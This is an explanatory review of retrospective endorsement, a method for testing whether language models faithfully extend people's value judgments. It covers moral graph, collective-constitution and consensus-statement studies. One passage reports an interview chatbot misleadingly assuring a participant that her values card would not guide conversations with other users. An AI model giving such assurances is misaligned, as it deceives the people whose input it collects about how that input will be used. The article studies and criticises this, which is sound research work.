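# Retrospective Endorsement by the Original Judges as a Test of Extended Value Judgments

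## What is tested when judges are shown an extension of their own judgments?

Retrospective endorsement tests whether a system has correctly generalised people's value judgments. People first judge a few cases. The system, usually a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of writing), then produces verdicts for cases these people never considered. Researchers ask the same people whether they endorse the new verdicts.

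Developers can ask people how a chatbot should behave in a few hundred situations, but users will bring it millions. For the rest, developers have to extrapolate from the judgments they collected. These extrapolations need to be tested because they can go wrong without anyone noticing.

Suppose Ruth, a retired schoolteacher, judges whether a chatbot should answer each of three medical questions or refer the person asking it to a clinician. She decides it should answer someone with a cold who asks for the daily limit on paracetamol, and a man who asks what "benign" means on his biopsy report. When a woman whose blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy asks whether to stop taking them, Ruth decides the chatbot should refer her. Ruth is the original judge, the person whose value judgments serve as the source, and her three decisions are the source judgments. "Judge" here does not mean a court judge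 or a model that grades other models.

Late at night, a man with back pain who takes a prescribed blood thinner asks a fourth question, whether he can add ibuprofen. Ruth has never considered this case. A model is given her three answers and concludes that the chatbot should refer him. That conclusion is an extended verdict, and the step from her answers to it is the extension. The model also gives the reason that Ruth sent the dizzy woman to a clinician and both questions involve a prescribed medicine.

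### Ways of extending a judgment

One family of methods works by analogy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed storing public judgments on chatbot cases as precedents. In their example, members of the public would rate possible replies to a request for legal advice, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, built such a procedure. A program retrieves the past cases worded most like the new one, a person or a language model picks out the real precedents, and the decision follows from those. They tried it on comment moderation and toxicity ratings. In four of five groups, the language-model version matched the group's existing decisions 21 to 33 percentage points more often than a model working from written guidelines. In Ruth's case, the closest precedent is probably the dizzy woman's, so the verdict is "refer".

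Another approach infers rules. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a model propose principles that might explain each of a set of preferences between two texts, then kept the principles that best reconstructed the original choices. In one experiment they inferred rules from 65 preferences and tested them on 65 others. The preferences in this experiment were reversed on purpose, so that the model could not succeed by following its own defaults. With the inferred rules it agreed with 66% of the unseen choices, against 27% without them. The rules clearly carried information, but Findeis and colleagues call them a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. Ruth's answers show why:

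| Case | Ruth's answer | Rule: refer if a prescribed medicine is involved | Rule: refer if the person may change a treatment a doctor ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol limit | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Stopping blood-pressure tablets | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| Meaning of "benign" | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Ibuprofen with a blood thinner | Not yet judged | Refer | Answer |

Both rules fit everything she said, but they give different answers in the new case. Reasons help to choose between them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". Two replies politely ask for clarification, and an annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator's written reason is that the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase in English, sounded dismissive. From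 the choice alone, an outsider would guess that the annotator likes detail.

A third possibility is to collect principles instead of cases. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public contributed statements about how an AI should behave and voted on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises relying on principles because a model has to know what each one means in the abstract, and how a principle applies to a new case is hard to predict. Ruth might vote for "be careful with medicines" without knowing which verdict on the ibuprofen question it would lead to. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that participants could have been shown examples of model behaviour, to tie the principles to outcomes.

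Finally, a model can retrieve values cards. A values card briefly describes what a person attends to when making a choice that matters to them. A language model helps write the card, and the person approves it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) link these cards into a moral graph, a network that records which values participants think are wiser in each context. A chatbot then picks the card whose context matches the conversation. If Ruth's card is about whether a person can get help in time, the late hour is a reason to answer the man directly.

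So different methods can give the same judge opposite verdicts on the same question. Her three source judgments don't settle which verdict is hers, so somebody has to ask her.

### The steps of the test

1. Collect source judgments from the original judge, with her reasons if possible.
2. Extend them to new cases.
3. Return to the same person. Before showing her anything, ask for her own answer to the new case. This is her blind judgment.
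4. Show her the extended verdict, usually with the reasons for it.
5. Record whether she endorses it, rejects it or is unsure.

If researchers only ask Ruth whether she endorses an extension of her judgments, they learn what she accepts but not whether she would have reached the same judgment on her own. To learn that, they also need her blind judgment, made before she sees the extension.

Qualitative researchers have long done something similar, called member checking. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as returning preliminary findings to participants for review, clarification or correction. A typical question is "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?" (*Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement*). However, Rakowski and colleagues cite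 a review of 227 interview-based conservation studies in which only 14% reported returning results to participants.

*'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, a study of voice and silence in healthcare, describes a member check in which all 17 participants were sent interpretive summaries and none asked for a change. The paper notes this but does not treat it as agreement. An endorsement test should likewise not count Ruth as endorsing an extension if she never replies.

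Two numbers come out of the procedure, and a third from subtracting them. Blind agreement, A, is the share of new cases on which the extended verdict matches the blind judgment. The endorsement rate, E, is the share of extended verdicts that original judges accept after seeing them. The endorsement gap is the difference between the two, on the same or equivalent cases:

A = verdicts that match the blind judgment ÷ new cases judged blind

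E = verdicts endorsed ÷ verdicts shown

Endorsement gap = E − A

Suppose Ruth judges 20 new cases. The model's verdict matches her blind judgment on 13 of them, and she endorses 17 of the 20 verdicts after seeing them. Then A is 0.65, E is 0.85 and the gap is 0.20. With only two possible answers, a coin toss would give an A of about 0.5, so 0.65 is a modest score regardless of E. The gap can also be negative if Ruth rejects verdicts that she had reached herself earlier. Experiments are needed to find out how large the gap is and what it consists of.

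### Would you have said it, does it follow, do you accept it?

The question "Do you endorse this?" is vague. Ruth could interpret it in at least three ways and might answer each one differently.

Ruth's answer to "Is this what you would have said?" is no. She would have had the chatbot warn the man at once that the combination can cause bleeding, because he might swallow the tablet before he reached a clinician.

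When the judge is asked *Does this follow from what you said?*, she supposes it does. She referred the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, and a blood thinner is a prescribed medicine too.

When asked whether she accepts it now, the judge again says yes. The explanation on her screen adds that the chatbot cannot know what else the man is taking, which had not occurred to her.

If a judge's blind judgment differs from the extension but she endorses the extension after seeing it, it counts as a success when scored against her final answer and as a miss when scored against her blind judgment. Both scores are correct, but the first measures whether she accepts the extension once she has seen it, and the second measures whether it predicted her own judgment.

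Ruth could just as easily agree that the verdict follows, find it unacceptable, and decide that she was too quick to refer the dizzy woman. The model would then have properly extended a faulty source judgment. Or she might have said "refer" all along because the man wrote late at night and sounded confused, a reason that appears in none of her three cases. In that case, the model reached the right verdict by luck.

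Even a yes to "does it follow?" is weaker evidence than it seems. Two rules fit Ruth's earlier answers, so she may mean only that she can see how the model reached its verdict, and she might say the same of the opposite verdict.

The timing of the question matters as well as its wording, as *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) illustrates. The study comes close to a full run of the test, though it used casual chat and a questionnaire as source material instead of verdicts on cases. Twenty people talked to a chatbot for about a month. A model then answered five value-laden questions on each person's behalf, and participants rated four unlabelled answers to each question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers from a persona designed to be their opposite averaged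 2.27. The right comparison for the 4.83 is the depersonalised baseline, which scored 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale.

These ratings were blind to the source of each answer, but participants could see the answer when they decided whether it was like them. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Yun and colleagues draw a similar line between perceived and actual alignment, and warn that the rhetorical force of an explanation may sway a user. In their study, two reasonable questions produced very different results. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, but when comparing two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 had preferred the one drawn from their own questionnaire answers to the one the model inferred.

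People can also judge a verdict differently from the reasons given for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. One adviser shared the decision that the participant's values favoured, another shared the participant's reasons but recommended the opposite decision, and the third shared both the decision and the reasons. Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, with 40% of choices. Park and colleagues inferred each favoured decision from a values questionnaire, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" option. Even so, a person who accepts a verdict with reasons attached may be accepting mainly the reasons, so a careful test has judges assess each separately.

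### Fidelity, quality and fairness

The test is meant to measure fidelity, which is how well an extension matches what the original judges believe. A faithful verdict can be a bad one. If Ruth believed that chatbots should discuss any drug combination with anyone, a faithful extension would reproduce that belief, though a pharmacist might be appalled. A model could also produce excellent medical policy without using Ruth's judgments at all. The pharmacist is the right person to assess the quality of a verdict, but her approval is not evidence that it reflects Ruth's views.

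Perceived fairness is a separate matter. Ruth may be satisfied that researchers treated her answers with respect and gave them the same weight as everyone else's, without having seen any of the resulting verdicts. Klingefjord and colleagues asked about this kind of fairness when they asked participants whether their value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph. They say that they collected opinions of the graph, not of how a model aligned with it behaves.

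The distinction explains why researchers go back to the original judges. New participants can say whether a verdict is popular or sensible. Bell and colleagues, for instance, inferred two sets of principles from existing data and showed both to 51 newly recruited people, of whom 41 personally preferred the set based on written reasons. That is good evidence that the set appeals to people, but it cannot show that the principles capture what the original annotators had in mind. Bell and colleagues advise developers to verify such principles with the relevant stakeholders before using them. A stranger could perhaps say whether a verdict follows from Ruth's three answers, but only Ruth knows what else lay behind them.

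The original judge's answers are imperfect evidence, because she may have forgotten her reasons or changed her mind, or she may want to be agreeable. These are reasons to ask her carefully, since no one else can supply her blind judgment.

### When the judgments come from a group

Most real projects pool the judgments of many people, so the model extends a combined record that may not match any one judge's views. In the example, Ruth chose to answer the first and third questions and refer the second. If two more judges joined her, Tom might refer only the third question and Ines only the first. The majority would then favor answering every question, though none of the three judged that way and each thinks some questions belong with a clinician. A model given only the majority record has no examples of referral, and will probably have the chatbot answer the man with back pain.

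Blind agreement also needs restating, because researchers have to say whether they are comparing a verdict with each person's blind judgment or with the majority's. If 60 of 100 judges would refer the man and 40 would answer him, a verdict that matches the majority still matches only 60% of individual blind judgments. An A of 0.6 would then be mediocre as a measure of agreement with individuals, even though the verdict matches the majority perfectly. Chen and Zhang's accuracy figures compare verdicts with the majority.

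The question "Do you accept it now?" is ambiguous in the same way. Ruth can reject a verdict as her own view but accept it as the group's, as someone who lost a vote might accept the result. Her yes is then closer to a statement about fairness than to evidence that the verdict is faithful to the original judgments.

It is unclear whether individuals can judge a pooled result. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, note that participants in member checking struggle with findings that researchers have aggregated and stripped of context. They add that a participant who disagrees may be offering another legitimate interpretation rather than exposing an error. Rakowski and colleagues, who wanted feedback on findings about whole communities around a Vietnamese national park, did not limit their sessions to the original participants,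 and 52 of the 88 people who took part were new. Including newcomers is defensible when the claim is about a community and any resident can speak to it, but they cannot stand in for the original judges when the claim is about what those particular people judged. The original judges also need to know whether they are answering for themselves or for the group.

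## What did participants endorse in the moral graph trial?

In 2023, Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to contentious questions. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Large majorities approved of the descriptions of their own values and the positions of those values in the moral graph, but the researchers did not ask anyone to approve a verdict on a new case.

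Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

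### The interview and the card

A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. People often start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot had instructions to look for the value behind it. It could ask what good thing a rule protects, when the participant had lived by the value, or whom they admire for living by it. It also asked what they paid attention to in those situations.

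The chatbot used each participant's answers to draft a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes until the card satisfied them, and 97% ended up with a card.

By design, a card does not specify what ChatGPT should answer. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), argues that people who disagree about the right answer can still agree on what it should take into account. That may well be true, but it also means that two participants can approve the same card while wanting opposite answers.

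Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, in which a participant's objection is left unresolved. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion is murder. After several rounds of questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She still refused. When it asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

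The printed card doesn't mention her condition, and the chatbot's assurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to build one model that would work across ideologies and cultures, so her card could have helped shape its answers to Muslims and Buddhists after all. The researchers collected the card for a different use from the one she approved. A single interview can't show how often this happened, but a count of approved cards would include hers as a success.

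Many participants also approved a card drafted from someone else's interview. About 485 people reached a card, but the graph contains only 85 distinct values. If a new card closely matched an existing one, the program showed the participant the existing one and asked how well it represented what they cared about. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 95% felt that this card represented them well. This is encouraging if the matches were good, but cards general enough to suit almost anyone would produce the same result, and the researchers don't report showing people a card that shouldn't have matched.

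The conversation may also change the values it is meant to record. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants completed a questionnaire on their value priorities before and after discussing another person's dilemma with a language model, and a third time after a task without AI. Talking to the model temporarily shifted their priorities towards a personal focus. The moral graph interview had a different purpose, but it too pressed people for personal stories. A participant might recognise herself in a card at the end of the chat but less so a week later, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no later check.

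*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper from the same group, raises a related worry about rival methods that store values as free text. When a user is satisfied with a specification produced in a long dialogue with an AI system, the system may have understood the user or subtly manipulated them, and according to the paper there is no clear way to tell which. It argues that structured formats like the values card offer more protection. But participants also produced their cards through a dialogue with an AI system, so the same doubt applies to the cards until someone tests for manipulation.

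### Did the person in the story become wiser?

After the interview, participants helped decide how the values fit together. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what really mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns. This is hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote stories about people who had moved from one value to another.

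For each story, the model first named something that both values were really about, then explained what had become clearer about the first value, and then described how the points on that value's card now applied. In one story, a person who used to focus on instilling discipline realises that the aim all along was achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. Each participant read three such stories, which the program picked for their similarity to the participant's own concerns, and voted on whether the person in each had become wiser.

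A pair of values became a link in the graph if a majority agreed. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way, or if the votes were too scattered across the possible answers. Of 71 candidate links with enough votes, they dropped only 2 because voters disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper reports a finished graph of 85 values and 100 links. With three stories for each of 500 people, there were at most about 1,500 votes, or 15 per link on average.

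Disputed links were rare, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that people agree about values more than they seem to. But participants voted on fictional people, in stories written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves the process open to the model's biases, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest using real accounts from users' conversations instead.

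GPT-4 could also write the story with the values reversed, about a parent who outgrows curiosity and discovers discipline. If a second group of participants thought this parent had also become wiser, the votes would mostly reflect the storytelling. If they didn't, the lack of disputes would be much better evidence of agreement. The paper reports no such comparison.

The ranking of the values goes further than the participants' votes. Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning value in each context using PageRank, a web page ranking algorithm that passes support along chains of links. Suppose one participant votes that empathy is wiser than giving advice, and another votes that patience is wiser than empathy. Patience benefits from both votes, although neither person compared it with giving advice. The first participant might even think that giving advice is wiser than patience.

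This feature is useful because it can raise a value that few people would name themselves. The researchers found 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As the researchers added more links, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. They interpret this as a sign that the method brings out relevant experience. However, a value that wins this way ranks highly partly because of endorsements that the algorithm inferred. The researchers say the assumption behind these inferences seems to hold for at least one step along the chain but needs more study.

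### Two results of 89%

The two headline results are nearly identical percentages. The first is that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well the values they had put forward and voted for captured what mattered to them. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement, so the result combines firm and lukewarm answers. The question also combined the values participants put forward with their votes, so a participant who liked her card but had doubts about her votes on the stories could give only one answer.

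The researchers also checked whether people with strong ideological views felt less well represented. A language model rated how ideological each participant's opening message was, and the ratings were unrelated to the survey answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the interview gets past slogans without making people feel that someone has tried to convert them. But almost nine in ten answers were at the top two points of the scale, which left little variation for ideology to explain.

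For the second result, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. The paper describes this result in three ways:

| Part of the paper | What 89% of participants endorsed |
|---|---|
| Abstract | The final moral graph is fair, even if their own value did not win |
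| Results | Their own value ended up in a fair position |
| Appendix on ideology | The winning, wiser value deserves to rank ahead of their own |

These are different claims. Someone who saw three values out of 85 can't judge the whole graph. Ruth could find it fair that her card ranked below a more popular one and still think the voters were wrong. The results section describes what participants saw and what the researchers asked, so it is the safest guide to what the 89% means. Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest that people can check the moral reasoning of a system wiser than themselves, but that suggestion requires the stronger claim in the appendix.

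### The comparison with Polis

To test whether paid volunteers would be this positive about any reasonably pleasant process, Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two deliberations on Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants representative of the US. One repeated the public exercise from *Collective Constitutional AI*, using the same request for help in picking a chatbot's rules and 25 of the original starting statements. The other was about how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion question.

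The moral graph process scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question, so the politeness of paid participants can't fully explain its high scores. Something about the process made people feel better represented.

It is less clear what participants were endorsing. In the moral graph trial, they had a private conversation with a chatbot that thanked them, restated their views and asked for more. The Polis deliberation on abortion instead began with the first 25 opening messages from those interviews, the unrefined answers that the interview was designed to improve. Participants may have felt better represented because the card captured their values, or because they had felt listened to for several minutes. A better control would give participants the same interview, then show them a card made from someone else's interview.

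The second 89%, from the question about fair positions, has no baseline. Only moral graph participants answered that question, because Polis has no graph in which to place a person's value.

### Do the cards transfer to other questions?

The trial came closest to testing an extension when it checked whether cards also apply to questions other than the one that produced them. Participants saw six cards, some written for the question they had chosen and some for the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards written for their own question 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time.

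Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise. If the cards were tied to the details of abortion or homework, cards from other scenarios should have done worse. A card about helping people make their own informed decisions, for example, is relevant to both the pregnant girl and the worried parent.

The same numbers would appear if the cards were so vague that, like horoscopes, they suited nearly everyone. Participants would then have no reason to prefer cards written for their own question, and the tie would be weak evidence that a card captures anything specific.

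On average, participants picked about 2.3 of the six cards they saw, which counts against the idea that they liked them all. But they may have picked the cards that sounded best, or only as many as they thought the task called for. In either case, their picks wouldn't show that those cards give useful guidance on the question.

How the program chose the six cards makes the result even harder to interpret. It took the 12 cards with the highest approval rates and the 12 newest, ranked them by how similar their wording was to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A card from another question was therefore most likely to appear if it resembled something the participant had just approved. The program would tend to leave out cards that made no sense outside their original question, so participants couldn't reject them. The researchers could have tested transfer more directly by adding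 cards chosen at random from the other questions, along with a few that participants clearly ought to reject.

The check also used the wrong judges for an endorsement test. If a card from the parenting question appeared under the abortion question, a participant who had chosen the abortion question judged it. Nobody asked the original judge, the person behind the parenting card, whether it expressed what she would want in the abortion case.

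Even her approval of the card would not settle whether she would endorse ChatGPT's response. She might agree that "Igniting Curiosity" applies to the question about the January 6 weapons, but ChatGPT could act on the card by describing the weapons in detail or by asking what made the user interested in them, and she might object to either response.

### Nobody judged the model's answers

The paper contains one example of a model using the graph on a new case. An author, playing a parent whose child doesn't want to take prescribed Ritalin, talked to a version of GPT-4 that retrieved cards from the graph and used them in its replies. Klingefjord and colleagues offer the conversation as further evidence that the values generalise. It does extend the graph from three questions to a fourth, but no participant rated the conversation.

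The researchers acknowledged that they had collected opinions only about the graph. They also warned in their 2023 report that participants had evaluated only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once a graph had consequences some participants disliked. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to generate replies from the cards and make sure users felt the replies represented their values as they had meant them. Adding a blind judgment beforehand would make this the full test.

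Other projects have gone further in this direction. Yun and colleagues showed people answers to new questions and asked whether the answers were like them. OpenAI's CoVal project collected written criteria from the public and found that scores based on these criteria could predict human rankings of AI responses, even though those rankings had not gone into the scores. This test is closer to measuring blind agreement than asking people whether they like the criteria.

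In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for follow-up work on moral graphs, Klingefjord planned to train a model on synthetic data and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the final report on the grant gives no results. A project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the starting point as a large synthetic moral graph, so the values would not come from interviews with the public.

The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model trained on synthetic conversations, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024). To create these conversations, a language model identified what deserved attention in each user question and generated a reply to match. The institute then had 78 crowd workers evaluate replies to questions outside the training data, and they found WiseLLama's replies more interesting and novel. These workers had not supplied the values behind the model, so their approval is evidence of the replies'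 quality but not of their fidelity to those values.

There appears to be no published test in which the people whose values went into a moral graph judged the behaviour of a model trained on it. None of the post titles that the Meaning Alignment Institute had listed by February 2026 announces a new trial with participants. That month, the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* still described it as an open research question how to tell whether a model has integrity, meaning that it acts consistently with its character.

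## What have collective constitution projects asked their participants to endorse?

Collective constitution projects go further than the moral graph trial because their developers train a model on what the public supplied. A constitution here is a list of written principles for an AI system. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution and trained a model on it.

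Collective constitution projects have asked their participants to endorse only the individual principles, not the finished constitution or the model's answers.

### Voting on principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. On a modified version of Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity.

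To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by its support in both:

Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees but only 72% of the other does, it scores 0.72, even though total support is still 86% when the groups are the same size. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would qualify and the second would narrowly miss.

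All these votes are source judgments. Participants who vote for a respectful AI do not thereby endorse the trained model, just as Ruth did not endorse the verdict on ibuprofen by making her three medical decisions.

### Nobody voted on the finished constitution

Between the vote and the training, the researchers edited the statements. They merged overlapping ones, such as one asking for thoughtful and truthful answers and another asking for honest information. They also reworded each principle as an instruction for comparing two answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

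The researchers tried to keep these edits small, but they acknowledge that each one affects whether the principles still represent the public's preferences. The paper reports no step at which participants checked the result.

Participants who approved individual statements didn't necessarily approve of the whole constitution either. The average participant voted on 34 statements, about an eighth of those that passed moderation. A principle could also enter the constitution when more than a quarter of one group had not agreed with it. Nobody knows how many participants would have accepted all 95 ideas together, or how they would have settled conflicts between the ideas, which the researchers left to the model.

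A survey comparing two whole constitutions provides evidence that the difference matters. Of the 51 participants, 41 preferred the one that Bell and colleagues had produced with Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that uses people's written reasons and general statements of their values. The other constitution was inferred from preferences alone. For governing AI across the US population, 40 participants preferred the grounded constitution.

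When another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions, the advantage disappeared. Ratings of personal agreement and suitability for the general population showed no statistically significant difference, and the rival's principles averaged slightly higher on every question. Personal agreement averaged 4.4 out of 5 for the grounded principles and 4.6 for the rival's, so people liked nearly everything they saw. If that is typical, votes on separate principles are a poor guide to which constitution people would choose.

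The written reasons behind the grounded constitution came from annotators who had compared chatbot answers for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the general values came from respondents to the PRISM survey. Bell and colleagues did not go back to either group.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because half of the ten grounded principles came from the PRISM survey and the rival constitution had no such source. Of the explanations people gave for their choices, all 70 that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. These themes are much more common in PRISM than in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Fairness, for example, appears in 11.5% of PRISM entries and 0.7% of HelpSteer2 reasons. The grounded constitution may have won because of the values added from PRISM, with the written reasons contributing little.

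### Who judged the trained models?

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. The stated goal was behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, but the researchers say they had no direct measure of that. They ran standard tests instead:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
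|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, summarise how often people prefer one model to another. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness was only just significant. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the models were close.

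The public model did better on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, with lower bias scores in all nine categories. It did slightly worse on a test of how closely a model's opinions resemble those of Americans, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. The researchers think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often. The lower score needn't count against the model, since people can hold strong political opinions and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

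The human ratings came from US workers on Surge AI, a paid annotation platform. They chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The paper does not report that any of the 1,002 original participants rated or even saw an answer from the model trained on their principles. The Surge AI workers' choices are therefore evidence of the model's quality but not of its fidelity to the participants' principles.

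The researchers also compared some answers themselves. The public constitution asks for responses that are as unbiased and objective as possible. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public model declined more often. The researchers consider this consistent, because objectivity can mean following the evidence on factual matters and staying out of subjective ones. That reading is sensible, but a participant who voted for objectivity might have wanted both sides of every political question explained, and only the participants could say whether the model's answers matched what they meant.

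Bell and colleagues also trained models on their two constitutions and judged the answers themselves. They read 100 responses from each model to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's responses and 37% of the other model's. They did not show these responses to survey participants because many of the prompts were highly toxic. This was a reasonable precaution, but milder prompts would have made an endorsement test possible.

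### Statements written from people's own opinions

Some research on group agreement has asked people to rate text that a model wrote from their opinions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Each participant wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft. The researchers showed the group the draft with the highest predicted average agreement, and participants rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

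Participants preferred these consensus statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time. In a separate comparison with 189 participants, people preferred their favourite consensus statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. Bakker and colleagues criticise earlier work on summarising opinions for relying on outsiders, who can judge whether a summary makes sense but not whether the people whose opinions it summarises accept it.

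Their study also includes a control that the constitution projects lack. For some statements, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, the people left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less than the people included, while ratings of the statements' quality hardly differed. So the model was responding to what these particular people wrote, and this affected how much they agreed with the result. The difference is modest, though. Even people who had no part in a well-written compromise seem to agree with it a good deal, although some of them probably shared the views of those who did.

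Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, then runs a simulated election to choose a winner. Participants criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in total.

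In the main comparison with humans, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as mediator. The others saw a statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also reported more personal agreement with the machine's statements. When 155 outside raters compared the statements, they rated the machine's as clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from better writing.

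In another experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the critiques by having 245 people compare revised statements that a machine generated using their critiques with statements generated without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so they didn't prefer revisions just because of the effort they had put in.

In a survey after each discussion, participants said in two-thirds of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. This could mean that the machine put their view into better words, or that their view had changed. In 30% of cases, they did report moving closer to the group. We can't tell which explanation is right from answers to "Do you personally agree with this statement?" Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process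 without fully sharing the view in it.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The machine does well largely because it picks the draft that it predicts people will approve. This is a good way to find common ground, but it makes approval a weaker test of fidelity, because a statement can win by leaving out something a participant cared about that the others would have disliked.

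### A fresh sample and a hidden rating

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, wanted to represent several camps instead of finding one compromise. They asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and had a language model produce five statements, each meant to capture the view of a fifth of the population. A different group of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

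After collecting the ratings, the researchers matched 20 people to each of the five statements to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 had given their matched statement a rating of "excellently" or "exceptionally". This high number reflects the best overall match between people and a varied set of statements. With five statements that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same opinions, the same procedure gave 78 people.

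The result shows how well five statements cover American opinion, but the original 100 people never saw them.

The original participants did contribute to a different, less discussed test. In the first survey, they had rated five example statements. For each person, the researchers hid one rating and had the model predict it from the person's written answers and other four ratings. When two hidden ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was still correct 83.3% of the time when the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, so it wasn't just detecting which statements were popular.

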